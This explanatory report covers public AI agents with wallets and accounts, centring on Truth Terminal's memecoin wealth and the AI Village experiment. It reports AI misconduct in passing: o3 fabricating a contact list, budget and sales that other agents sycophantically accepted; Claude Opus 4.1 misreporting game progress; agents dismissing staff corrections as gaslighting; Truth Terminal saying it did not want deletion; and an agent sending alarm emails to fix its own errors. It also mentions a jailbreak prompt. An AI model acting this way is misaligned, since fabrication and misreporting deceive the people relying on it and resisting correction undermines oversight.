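# AI agents operating in public with money, accounts and audiences

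## What a public AI agent consists of and who controls each part

A public AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that acts on the open internet while outsiders watch it, write to it and sometimes pay it. A language model on its own takes in and produces text. Since 2024, developers have connected these models to social-media accounts, email and cryptocurrency wallets, set them open-ended goals and let them run for weeks or months. Truth Terminal, a bot that posts on social media, came to hold cryptocurrency worth tens of millions of dollars. In the AI Village, groups of agents raise money, organise events and look for readers.

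People carry out many of the steps in these cases, and which steps they carry out varies a good deal. Accounts often name the agent as the only actor, saying that the AI made a fortune or built a following. To work out who did what, readers need to know what parts an agent has.

### How a language model becomes an agent

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition many developers now accept. A tool is any operation that the surrounding software can perform when the model outputs an instruction to do so, such as clicking a mouse, running a command or sending a message.

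Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the loop for agents that use an ordinary desktop computer. A server sends the model a prompt containing its instructions, a menu of tools, its saved notes and a record of recent events. The model replies in a fixed format that names one tool and the details, such as a click at certain coordinates. The server performs the click, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt. The model then picks another action, and the loop repeats.

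*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process formally. An agent is a pair (Core, T), where Core is the language model and T is the set of tools it may use. At each step, Core receives the transcript so far, *h*, and returns some text, *y*, and a set of tool calls (*t*, *x*), each naming a tool *t* and an input *x*. The software runs each call and adds the result, *r*, to the transcript, which Core receives at the next step. Because Core is probabilistic, the same transcript can lead to different actions on different runs.

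The model can act only through software that somebody wrote and somebody runs. If T contains no route to a payment system, the agent cannot pay anyone. A general-purpose tool such as a web browser or a command line makes T much harder to bound, because the agent can use it to reach services that nobody listed in advance.

An agent's memory also works through text. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so a long-running agent needs a way to carry information from one session to the next. In the AI Village, according to Binksmith, the software prompts each agent after every 40 actions to write down what to keep. The agent then starts a fresh session with those notes, and must shorten them when they grow too long. Information gets lost in this process, and an agent that leaves its Twitter account out of its notes may never tweet again.

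Each round also needs a trigger, which can be a message from a person or a timer. OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, has a periodic "heartbeat" that wakes the agent without a prompt. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) observes that this heartbeat produces posts at regular intervals and that human prompting disrupts the pattern.

Developers call the software around the model a scaffold or a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the scaffold as the instructions and tools the model works from, and the harness as the program that calls the model, runs its tool calls and determines when to stop. That distinction matters mostly to people who train models, so this report uses "scaffold" more broadly, for all the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. The operator is the person or organisation that runs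 the agent, pays for it and can stop it.

### An account, a wallet and an audience

An agent working on its operator's private files has all of the above. A public agent also has an account from which it can post or send mail, an audience, and usually a wallet.

The account is a login on somebody else's platform. The scaffold stores the password or access token, and the operator, who normally set up the account, can use it too. Readers have no direct way to tell whether the model wrote a post. Grigor and colleagues treat whoever controls the machine as the main adversary because that party can swap the model, alter its inputs, invent or suppress its outputs, or publish only the flattering ones. They report that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain. They propose attaching a cryptographic proof to each output to show that it came from the declared model and instructions.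 Making a call with the type of proof they recommend for commercial models typically took less than three times as long as making an ordinary call. An operator could still delay or withhold outputs, so a verified post is good evidence of where that post came from but weaker evidence that nobody steered the account.

A crypto wallet stores two keys, according to *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The coins themselves are recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. The public key works like an email address, in that anyone who has it can send funds to the wallet. The private key authorises payments out. Nobody can replace a lost private key, so losing it means losing access to the funds.

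Custody means practical control of that private key, whoever is said to own the money. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls the key a bearer asset because anyone who holds it can move the funds, and no one can reverse the transfer. The operator may keep the key and sign whatever payments the agent proposes, or a custody company may hold it. A programmable wallet may let the agent spend under rules that someone else has set. The key may also be stored in the scaffold, where the agent can sign payments unaided. People tend to say that an agent with this last arrangement has its own money, but the scaffold usually runs on a machine the operator controls, in which case the operator can copy the key. Special hardware can hide a program's secrets from the machine's owner, but Grigor and colleagues found only experimental use of it in ElizaOS, a popular toolkit for crypto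 agents.

One reason to use cryptocurrency is that banks require a natural person with a verified identity, while using a wallet requires only the key, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out. Another, according to *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025), is that a bank can freeze an account or halt a payment, while outsiders generally can do neither on a blockchain. The second paper does find some points of control, namely the exchanges that turn crypto into ordinary money, the companies that hold keys for customers, and the issuers of some dollar-linked tokens.

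Much of the money in the public cases was in memecoins. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* describes these as crypto assets inspired by internet memes, characters, current events or trends, with little or no function and a price that depends mainly on demand and speculation. In the staff's view, they are generally not securities, so federal securities law does not protect buyers.

Reports of an agent's memecoin wealth nearly always give a paper value: the number of tokens held times the latest price. The figure can be far above what a sale would bring, because the latest price may come from a small trade and there may be few buyers behind it. A simple case shows the size of the gap. Many tokens trade against a pool, which holds some tokens and some dollars and sets the price by the ratio between them. Under the commonest rule, and ignoring fees, someone who sells *s* tokens into a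 pool of *P* tokens and *D* dollars receives

*D* × *s* / (*P* + *s*).

If a pool holds 1 million tokens and $10,000, the implied price is one cent per token. A holder of 10 million tokens has $100,000 on paper, but selling them all brings about $9,091, and no sale can bring more than the $10,000 in the pool. Real pools are often thinner than this one. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025), a study of market manipulation, reports that 88.1% of the memecoins it compared had less than 0.1% of their reported total value in liquidity, the money available to trade against. One coin had a reported value of $151 billion and almost no liquidity.

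The audience is everyone who reads, replies, shares, donates or trades. Human amplification is the part of an agent's reach or wealth that comes from these people promoting, funding, helping or speculating on it. Memecoins link the audience to the agent's wallet unusually closely. Attention moves the price, and anyone can send tokens to a public address unasked, so an agent's balance can rise without the agent doing anything.

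### Six questions about control

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) argues that a wallet does not make an agent autonomous, contrary to what companies that sell wallets for agents often claim. The paper separates an agent's capacity to act on its own perception and learning, which current agents have to a substantial degree, from resistance to tampering and shutdown, which agents need not have. A wallet adds neither of these. It automates payment, which conventional payment systems can also do.

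Operational autonomy here means how many steps an agent chooses and carries out without a person's approval, correction or help. It is easier to judge one step at a time, and six questions cover most of what matters.

1. Who chose the goal? An operator may set a narrow task, set a broad one, or invite the agent to pick. AI Village staff usually announce a new goal each week and now and then leave the choice to the agents.

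2. Who approves actions? *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent payments, counts a financial agent as autonomous only if it transacts without approval for each payment, and calls a system that needs confirmation a co-pilot. Approval can also cover some actions and leave others free. AI Village agents work on their computers as they like but must ask staff before they contact strangers. Willison (2026), writing about an agent that sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its own ordering mistakes, argued that operators should stay involved in any outbound action that affects other people.

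3. Who holds the keys? This covers the wallet's private key and also the account passwords, along with whatever email address or phone number can reset them.

4. Who pays for computing? Qu and colleagues list the running costs as model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Binksmith puts the AI Village's bill at around $10,000 a month, for more than 15 agents running four hours each weekday.

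5. Who repairs failures? Logins expire, software breaks, and agents misunderstand their own tools. AI Village staff pause the agents for technical faults and send perhaps one to four steering messages a week. Repairs seldom make it into a headline, and a project can depend on them completely.

6. Who can stop the agent? Where a sponsor supplies the accounts and computing, Qu and colleagues note, revoking them ends the matter. An agent with money of its own is still stuck if it depends on one server or one account, whatever its balance. The model's supplier is another party with a switch. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, raised this dependence against one supposedly self-funding agent, as Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports: highly centralised companies run the models. Stopping an agent does not bring back money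 it has already sent.

### One headline, three divisions of labour

Suppose an agent called Wren posts about wetland birds and displays a wallet address for donations. After a month the wallet holds $1,000, and a news site reports that the AI earned $1,000. Each column of the table describes a set-up that would fit the news story.

| | Supervised | Delegated | Windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal? | Operator: raise money for a named bird charity | Agent, told only to "do some good" | Operator: post about birds |
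| Who approves actions? | Operator edits every post | Nobody, up to a spending limit | Nobody |
| Who holds the keys? | Operator | Scaffold, with a copy kept by the operator | Operator |
| Who pays for computing? | Operator, $400 | Donations, $400 | Operator, $400 |
| Who repairs failures? | Operator, most days | Operator, twice in the month | Operator, once |
| Who can stop the agent? | Operator, platform, model supplier | The same | The same |
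| What is the $1,000? | Gifts, mostly from the operator's friends | Gifts from strangers who read the posts | Paper value of a memecoin that a stranger created and sent |

In the supervised arrangement, the model drafted text for a human fundraiser, who found the donors and spent $400 to collect $1,000. In the delegated one, the model chose the cause, wrote the appeals and replied to donors. The headline is therefore roughly fair, although $600 is left after costs and a person rescued the project twice. The windfall involved no fundraising. If the wallet holds 100,000 tokens priced at one cent each and the trading pool contains 20,000 tokens and $200, selling all the wallet's tokens would bring in about $167, less than half the month's computing bill.

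Different parties may control different parts of an agent. An agent may choose its own cause but need permission to post, or spend freely on a goal that someone else dictated. Outsiders can also check who controls some parts more easily than others. Marino and Juels note that blockchain transfers and addresses are public but the identities behind them are not. Anyone could confirm that $1,000 in tokens reached Wren's address, but the ledger would not show whether the model or the operator signed the next payment out.

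### The main public cases, 2024 to 2026

- 2024: Truth Terminal, a posting bot with a wallet and a memecoin following.
- 2024: ai16z, an investment fund that its makers presented as led by an AI agent.
- April 2025: the AI Village, a long-running group of agents with computers, accounts and a shared chat.
- 2025: AIxbt, a crypto-market agent that lost about $100,000 in ether to an attacker.
- 2025: Alpha Arena, a trading contest between language models.
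- Early 2026: Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.
- February 2026: Molty21, an OpenClaw agent that bought a server and AI credits for a second agent, according to Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d’un agent IA OpenClaw*.
- February 2026: an agent that the developer Sigil Wen announced as paying for its own existence.
- 2026: Lobstar Wilde, an OpenClaw agent known for a very large mistaken transfer.

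## Truth Terminal: how a posting bot came to hold millions

Truth Terminal is a language model that posts on X (formerly Twitter). Andy Ayrey, a designer and AI researcher, put it online in June 2024. Four months later its wallet held cryptocurrency worth over $1 million on paper, and estimates of its later peak reach tens of millions. Strangers gave it most of this, many of them hoping the bot would promote a memecoin they owned. Ayrey chose among the bot's draft replies, approved its posts and controlled its wallet.

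### The Infinite Backrooms

The project began in March 2024, when Ayrey launched the Infinite Backrooms, a website that hosted an endless conversation between two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model, according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024). Software passed each copy's reply to the other as its next message, so the exchange could run without him.

Ayrey still set its direction. According to a March 2025 profile in the online magazine Pirate Wires, he prompted one copy to dwell on self-awareness and consciousness. He gave the other a prompt then circulating among AI enthusiasts, which made it drop its usual assistant manner by having it simulate a computer. Getting a model to abandon the behaviour its developer trained into it is known as jailbreaking.

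The archive grew to about 9,000 conversations. Ayrey said the models drifted towards Hindu, Taoist or Buddhist ideas in roughly a third of them. In one, they invented a religion around Goatse, an obscene picture that early web users tricked one another into opening, and wrote "Goatse Gospels" that treat it as a source of spiritual insight. Across thousands of strange texts, the models were likely to produce one that people would want to repeat, but a person had to pick it out. Ayrey told the magazine that he saw at once how well the idea might spread.

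### From chat logs to a posting bot

Ayrey next wanted an AI version of himself that could talk to Claude indefinitely. He took Meta's Llama 70B, a model anyone can download, and fine-tuned it on his conversations with Claude Opus. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller body of text so that it writes like that text.

Accounts of the training material's size differ. Ayrey put it at perhaps 500 megabytes in an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. An article from the Argentine news site MDZ, *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, gives a figure of more than 500 pages, which would be only a megabyte or two of plain text. Ayrey's figure implies something like 80 million words, far more than one person could type, so the models presumably wrote most of it. That would fit *Existential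 Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), an academic paper on spiritual role-play with chatbots, which traces the training text to the conversations between copies of Claude.

A coding mistake then shaped the bot's character. Ayrey accidentally over-represented in the training data the moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse. Training adjusts a model to predict its examples, so an example that appears ten times counts ten times. He had hoped for a curious, reflective double but got a crude, attention-seeking one that resembled his teenage self on internet forums. The bot also wrote that it did not want him to delete it.

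Software called the World Interface connected the model to X. Know Your Meme reproduces the account's first post, dated 17 June 2024, so Pirate Wires is slightly late in dating the launch to July. The bot first mentioned the Goatse Gospels on 7 July.

In the middle of that month Ayrey told followers that there was "no unsupervised posting yet". He told Agnew that he selects branches, has the model complete them, and works towards something novel. Since the model can answer one prompt in many ways, Ayrey can generate several replies, keep one, have the model continue from there, and choose again. If he picked among four replies at each of five steps, he would be choosing one of 4⁵, or 1,024, possible paths. He could therefore have a large say in what the account posts without writing a word himself.

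Ayrey has insisted that the bot wrote all its own tweets, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He also approved them, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. These claims can both be true, since the bot could write the tweets while Ayrey decided whether to publish them. Descriptions of Truth Terminal as posting freely or independently are harder to defend. One appears in *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the summary of a podcast episode by two venture capitalists, one of whom had given the bot money.

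### Andreessen's $50,000

That donor was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. On 8 July 2024 he reposted Ayrey's post about what the bot would do with $5 million, and called for the bot to be freed. Truth Terminal replied with its plan and, in the public negotiation that followed, asked for a new processor, further tuning and some financial security. Andreessen offered a single grant of $50,000 in bitcoin and asked for an address to send it to. Ayrey later confirmed the money had arrived, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*.

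The best guess of Blockworks, a crypto news site, was that someone had nudged the bot toward Andreessen. No direct evidence settles this, but there was ample opportunity, because Andreessen was answering a post by Ayrey, and Ayrey was choosing which of the bot's replies to publish.

The bot could not have made the bitcoin wallet by writing text, because software has to compute the address from a private key. It is less clear how the address reached Andreessen. MDZ says that the bot invented a false one and that Ayrey created a genuine wallet and corrected the post. Moneycessity's newsletter *This AI Just Changed Investing Forever* quotes a milder admission that Ayrey made during the exchange, that the address was real but he had to trim the word "reflections" from the end of it.

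Ayrey's remark is the better evidence, since he made it at the time and about his own actions. It suggests that somebody had already created a wallet and given the model its address, which the model then copied incorrectly. The two versions could both be true if the bot first invented an address and later garbled the real one, but MDZ cites no source for the invented address. In both versions, a person created the wallet and corrected the message. MDZ's claim that the money would have vanished is also doubtful, because Bitcoin addresses contain a built-in check that a made-up string would almost certainly fail. Most wallet software would therefore have refused the payment.

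MDZ adds that the bot's first purchase was $1,000 paid to Ayrey for access to an image-generation service. The same article opens by saying that the AI cannot spend a cent, but the bot could spend money, though only with Ayrey's involvement.

### The GOAT token

During its exchange with Andreessen, well before anybody launched GOAT, the bot proposed a coin that only people who had engaged with it enough could buy. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* describes how users promptly began replying in bulk in the hope of qualifying. The rush faded over the following months, but crypto traders had learned from it that the account might one day be worth money to them.

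In October the bot posted about a new species of Goatse called "Goatseus Maximus" and promised to keep writing until it had brought it into existence. An anonymous user then created a coin with that name and the ticker GOAT on pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a memecoin on the Solana blockchain. Somebody tagged the bot in a post about the coin, and the bot endorsed it on 10 October. Ayrey denied creating GOAT. Andreessen denied any connection with it, according to *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an article by the blockchain analysis company Arkham.

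Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* called the endorsement an "apparently independent choice", but Ayrey sampled several answers from the model before letting it through. Repeated sampling is a reasonable way to check whether a reply is typical of a model, but it also gave Ayrey several answers to choose from and the option of posting nothing. The bot may well have supported GOAT consistently, but Ayrey decided to make that support public.

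The bot needed a second wallet to receive the gifts, because GOAT runs on Solana, not Bitcoin. Arkham reports that an X user prompted the bot to create one, the bot replied with an address, and users quickly sent tokens to it. Arkham acknowledges in the same article that the bot relied on people to create the wallet. Ayrey later confirmed that he managed it.

### Why strangers gave it tokens

Giving memecoins to someone with a large following can be a cheap way to advertise the coin. The giver keeps most of their tokens and sends a few to the recipient, who then has a financial reason to talk about the coin. If the recipient mentions it, more people buy it, the price rises, and the giver's remaining tokens are worth more.

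The arithmetic favours the giver. Someone who gives away a fraction *f* of their holding keeps 1 − *f* of it, and is back where they started once the price has risen by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*).

Giving away 2% of a holding requires a rise of about 2.04% to break even on paper, and giving away 10% requires about 11%. GOAT's market value doubled between 14 and 15 October, so anyone who held it throughout and gave away 2% would have been 96% ahead.

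A bot suits this scheme well because it reads its messages at all hours, has no professional reputation to lose, and may repeat whatever a user sends it. Pirate Wires reports that fans and scammers made thousands of coins in Truth Terminal's honour, constantly posted at it and sent tokens to its wallet, hoping for a mention. The bot once posted about a token after a user threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce its dealings with crypto accounts.

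Fartcoin, the most successful of these later coins, also took its theme from the bot's tweets. It reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025.

News coverage added to this cycle. Each rise in GOAT made the bot richer on paper and led to stories about the first AI millionaire. Those stories brought the bot more followers, which made a mention from it more valuable to the next donor. Marino and Juels write that the bot raised the value of its GOAT to over $1 million by promoting the coin. Its endorsement certainly helped, but many of the other people promoting the coin also owned it and stood to gain from a higher price.

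### How much the bot held

The published figures track the bot's rise fairly closely for October 2024 and become patchy after that.

| Date | GOAT market value | Bot's holdings on paper | Followers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week online | – | – | 8,000 | Pirate Wires |
| 14 October 2024 | Over $150 million | About $300,000 in GOAT | – | Know Your Meme |
| 15 October 2024 | Over $300 million | About $656,000 in all tokens | – | Arkham |
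| 18 October 2024 | – | Over $1 million | – | Know Your Meme |
| October 2024 | – | – | 113,000 | Blockworks |
| Under two weeks after launch | Over $800 million | – | – | Blockworks |
| Peak (undated) | $1.3 billion | – | – | Pirate Wires |
| March 2025 | – | – | About 250,000 | Pirate Wires |

On 14 October the bot's $300,000 was about 0.2% of GOAT's total market value. A day later it held 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000, again about 0.2% of the total. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* puts the coin's value at over $500 million a little more than a week after launch, and 0.2% of that is $1 million. The bot therefore seems to have become a millionaire almost entirely because the price rose, while its share of the coin stayed about the same.

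The BBC has given two peaks for the bot's holdings, about $50 million and $66 million, and MDZ repeats the second without a date or a source. GOAT cannot account for either figure, because the stake worth $635,000 in mid-October would have been worth less than $3 million when the coin's market value peaked at $1.3 billion. Other gifts must have made up the rest, and Fartcoin is the most likely candidate. The bot would have needed between 2% and 3% of all Fartcoin, at the coin's January 2025 value, to reach the BBC's figures.

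The two peaks may even be values of the same tokens at different times, since a 32% price rise turns $50 million into $66 million and memecoins can move that much in a few days. Both are paper values, and news that Truth Terminal was selling would probably have pushed the price down.

None of these totals shows what the bot's holdings are worth in late 2026. Its representatives have since sold some of its Fartcoin, and the remaining tokens are thinly traded and worth whatever they would sell for on the day.

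### Who gained and who lost

People who held GOAT or Fartcoin early and sold during the rise did best. A memecoin earns no income, so their gains came from later buyers. Nobody who bought GOAT at its $1.3 billion peak could later sell at a profit.

Ayrey also gained, at least on paper. In the statement that ChainCatcher reported, he said that other people had given him 1.25 million GOAT, which would have been worth about $410,000 at the 15 October price, and that he had passed some of it on to friends and AI researchers. He said he had not traded since the excitement began because he knew too much about how the bot worked for that to be fair. Whoever approves the bot's posts knows which coin it is about to praise before other traders do, and buyers had only Ayrey's word that he would not use that knowledge.

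The attention also made Ayrey's own account valuable, and in October 2024 a hacker took it over. Pirate Wires describes the hacker as a man in Australia who was "rugging people" and gambling away the proceeds at online casinos. In a rug pull, a promoter hypes a token, then sells their holdings or withdraws the money behind it, leaving other holders with nearly worthless tokens. The victims lost money because they trusted Ayrey, the bot's human keeper, and the hacker didn't need AI to exploit that trust.

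### The Truth Collective

By late 2024 Ayrey alone managed a wallet that the public regarded as the bot's, which exposed him to theft, suspicion and tax. An AI system cannot own property, so the tokens could count as his, and he might owe tax on their paper value even though selling them would never bring in that much. CryptoRank, a crypto data site, reports that lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving him with an outsized tax bill.

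In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation, the Truth Collective, to hold the wallets and the bot's intellectual property. Human custodians enable the bot to enter into contracts. Ayrey presented this as a short-term arrangement and said he eventually aimed to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*.

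One early task was to turn some of the paper wealth into usable money. Ayrey and a financial committee discussed how to do this without disrupting the market, and settled on a private sale of Fartcoin off the public exchanges. The buyer had to agree that the tokens would be "held responsibly", Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*. The foundation planned to keep the GOAT.

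The foundation separates the assets from Ayrey's personal property, which protects them better than a promise would, but it gives the bot no more control than before. People sit on the committee, sign the payments and interpret what the bot wants. They have some discretion in that interpretation, because Truth Terminal has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money.

### Who was steering whom

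Ayrey claims that the bot acts through him rather than alone. He told Agnew that the model was so funny and hard to forget that it had persuaded him to act on its behalf. He was unsure whether the agent was the model, the posting system that he steers, or the ideas themselves, which had led strangers to create coins and spread them.

The bot's text did change Ayrey's behavior, repeatedly and at some cost to him. He opened an account for the bot's appeals, fixed its bitcoin address, and later hired lawyers and founded an institution around it. He presumably would not have done these things for a duller model.

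Truth Terminal influenced Ayrey, as a novel can influence its readers, but he also influenced the bot, and only he could overrule the other. He withheld some of its tweets and filtered its crypto messages. When the market was most volatile, he announced that the wallet's holdings would stay as they were until there was a proper process for managing them.

Ayrey also had reasons to tell the story this way. He believes that what people write about AI today will shape later models trained on it, and he wants to fill that training data with hopeful examples. Pirate Wires describes him as "committed to the bit" of treating Truth Terminal as a sovereign being, partly for this purpose. His research lab, Upward Spiral, applies the same theory to models for paying customers. This doesn't make his account dishonest, but he did set out to create a story about an AI coming into its own.

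Truth Terminal can be read as art. CryptoRank reports that it started as an art project, and Ayrey has called it a study in how ideas spread. On this view, the performance includes the bot, Ayrey, the billionaire who bargained with the bot, and the traders who took up its religion. Asking whether the bot really wanted money is then a little like asking whether a character in a play did. But the people who bought GOAT spent real money, and many of them were not looking for a performance.

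*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* puts more weight on the audience. It places the case within a culture interested in "hyperstition", the idea that a story can become true because people believe it. A memecoin is a nearly perfect example, since its price depends on little except belief. The paper also points to the Eliza effect, the tendency to see a mind behind a program's words, and notes that even people who know in detail how chatbots work can feel it. Some of GOAT's buyers may have thought they were following a machine prophet. Others were surely playing along, or betting that somebody else would believe. All of these buyers would have pushed the price up, so GOAT's market value is very weak evidence of how many people took the bot seriously.

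The belief also had commercial value. Blockworks noted that buyers could justify choosing GOAT over millions of rival coins because AI agents had spent months bringing it about. Buyers were paying partly for the bot's supposed independence, so everyone who held the coin had a reason to exaggerate it.

This suggests how someone could use a similar arrangement to commit fraud. A dishonest operator could build an entertaining bot, claim that it acts alone, invite gifts to "its" wallet and keep the key. The operator would see each endorsement before the public did and could trade on it, then blame the bot when the price collapsed. There is no evidence that Ayrey did this, and he disclosed that he controlled the posts and the wallet, although inattentive followers could have missed it.

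## The AI Village: how groups of agents pursue a shared goal

The AI Village is a public experiment in which language-model agents from competing companies share a group chat and work towards goals that staff set. It began in April 2025 and was still running in December 2026. The staff mostly let the agents act, whereas Andy Ayrey chose among Truth Terminal's draft posts. The staff publish the chat, the agents' memories and their reasoning, so an outsider can trace a false claim from the agent that invented it to the agents that repeated it.

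### Kokotajlo's proposal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, suggested the project in August 2024 to Sage, a small non-profit that publishes explanations of AI under the name AI Digest. He was thinking of image generators, whose rapid improvement is much easier to grasp from what successive versions draw from one prompt than from a table of test scores. He thought a group of agents pursuing open-ended goals in public could make progress in autonomous AI visible in the same way. Viewers would see what agents could do and what they tended to do when nobody told them how to proceed.

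Kokotajlo later gave the project $100,000 and guessed that AI safety funders should spend about $4 million a year on it. Some funders disagreed, arguing that AI companies could use a realistic public test to find and fix their agents' weaknesses, and so build powerful systems sooner. Others worried that viewers who watched an agent get lost in its own documents would decide that the whole technology was a dead end. Kokotajlo accepted that the Village might help the companies a little, but he was betting that people would make better decisions about agents if they could see what agents do.

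Sage started with four models, which Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* lists as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. Each agent had its own Linux computer with internet access, a Google account for email and documents, and access to the shared chat. Agents keep their saved notes when the goal changes, so they can take habits and mistaken beliefs from one project into the next. Binksmith explains that agents can also query another model that reads the old chat logs, but they first have to realise that they have forgotten something.

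In the early months, anyone watching could write in the chat. Visitors helped agents that were stuck, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. Staff closed the chat to visitors in the summer of 2025. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, says they did so partway through a merchandise contest that ended in mid-July, while Binksmith says visitors could write until August. Binksmith is fairly confident that the agents have devised their own strategies since the chat closed, although they still read the web and receive email from strangers.

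The Village has grown a great deal:

| | April 2025 | End of 2025 | June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running | 4 | 11 | More than 15 | About 48 |
| Hours each weekday | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Agent-hours a week | 40 | 220 | More than 300 | About 1,900 |
| Agents hosted so far | 4 | 19 | – | 64 |

The 2025 figures come from Tekofsky, and the June 2026 figures come from Binksmith. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a profile of one agent, lists 64 past and present agents in an order that suggests 48 were active in December. The eight-hour day comes from the working notes in AI Digest's profile *Claude Opus 4.5*.

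In 2025 staff set 16 goals, ranging from raising money for charity to playing chess. Each lasted between 20 and 80 hours of running time, and usually all the agents worked on the same one. From July to November 2026 staff gave agents separate goals. Claude Opus 4.5 had to gain newsletter subscribers, Claude Opus 4.6 had to accumulate play money on a betting site, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had to build relationships with agents outside the Village. In the first half of December 2026 the goal was "Maximize your own joy".

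### How the agents divide the work

Once a goal is set, staff generally leave the agents to organise themselves. The agents announce what they are doing, ask one another for help, and keep shared documents and code. They have also tried rotating leadership, according to AI Digest's project timeline. Claude models write the summaries in this timeline and in the agent profiles, and AI Digest warns that these summaries may contain mistakes.

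Agents rarely refuse each other's requests. Other agents agreed to 96% of the 306 requests that Claude Opus 4.5 made of them, and followed through on 91%. Opus 4.5 was about as compliant with their requests. This makes it easy to delegate work, but an agent that agrees to nearly everything will also agree to bad ideas.

Dividing the work makes most sense when the agents have different abilities. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so it works by typing commands and sometimes asks other agents to click through a website for it. GLM-5.2 could not post to the newsletter platform Substack, so Opus 4.5 posted for it. After Grok 4 spent days failing to build a personal website, Claude 3.7 Sonnet built and published one on its behalf.

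Planning together has gone less well. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, describes a case in which staff gave the agents a tool for asking people to carry out tasks in the physical world and encouraged them to think up uses for it. Claude Opus 4 proposed a work of art visible from a satellite, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced to a scavenger hunt. The agents then praised each new suggestion and added to it. Kozobarich reports that within five minutes the plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors, a story passed between continents and a schedule covering 24 time zones.

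Each addition followed sensibly from the one before, and no agent asked whether the group could do any of it. The agents then lost two full days because they could not share a working link to an online form. A person eventually found the right address.

The agents also produce a lot of documentation. Kozobarich found that they write guides for newcomers without pointing newcomers to them, and record lessons that they later have to learn again. During a week set aside for debates in September 2025, they abandoned the debates to document supposed software bugs. They could not reproduce 48% of the bugs, and many were probably their own misclicks.

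### The 93-person contact list

In May 2025 staff asked the agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents needed guests, and o3, an OpenAI model that had joined the month before, told the others about a 93-person contact list that did not exist.

This was typical of o3. Tekofsky writes that when it could not find real data, it would generate plausible placeholders and then forget that they were fake. If a model's notes record that a list is ready, the model cannot tell from them in its next session whether anyone made the list. While planning the event, o3 also promised to fetch names from three groups, including its "personal alumni Slack", but Hindustan Times reports that none of the groups existed. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* reports that o3 also made up a phone, a budget and some merchandise sales.

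Any of the other agents could have avoided the mistake by asking to open the list o3 had invented. Instead they agreed with o3 and with each other until all of them treated the list as real. Tekofsky blames sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with whatever they have just read. The mistake took up more than eight hours of each agent's time. The Village was running four agents for two hours a day at the time, so the group lost at least four working days, or 32 agent-hours. The event still took place in a San Francisco park, with far fewer than 100 guests.

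Agreement is good evidence only if those agreeing have checked for themselves. Suppose an agent looking for a file wrongly reports finding it one time in ten. If three agents look separately and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand. If the three take o3's word instead, they will be wrong whenever o3 is. Someone reading the chat would see the same three confirmations in both cases.

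The agents' records can make this worse. Kozobarich describes another occasion when the agents spent a day searching for a document that did not exist. When staff told them so, they treated the correction as gaslighting because their logs contained long discussions of the document, though these showed only that they had looked for it. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that described the episode as a moment when agents trusted their collective experience over "official pronouncements".

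Kozobarich also cites an experiment on the "Mandela effect", a false memory that many people share. Researchers put agents into group discussions where other agents offered persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts, and the agents later adopted the false claims as memories. The experiment is better evidence for Tekofsky's explanation than the Village's logs, because the researchers introduced the falsehoods deliberately and then tested for them.

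Staff eventually retired o3, after months in which it repeatedly spread invented information.

### When copying helped

In August 2025 the agents competed to complete as many online games as they could in a week. Some announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. According to Tekofsky, the agents that switched ended with higher totals than they would have reached alone. When staff repeated the contest without letting agents share information, each agent stuck with the first game it had picked.

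The difference from the contact list is probably that an agent trying a recommended game soon sees whether it is making progress, so a bad tip wastes only a few minutes.

Even so, the scores may be unreliable. According to Hindustan Times, Claude Opus 4.1 reported good progress at Mahjongg Solitaire when it had only clicked on tiles that did not match. AI Digest's automated summary still lists the model as the likely winner, partly for finishing that game.

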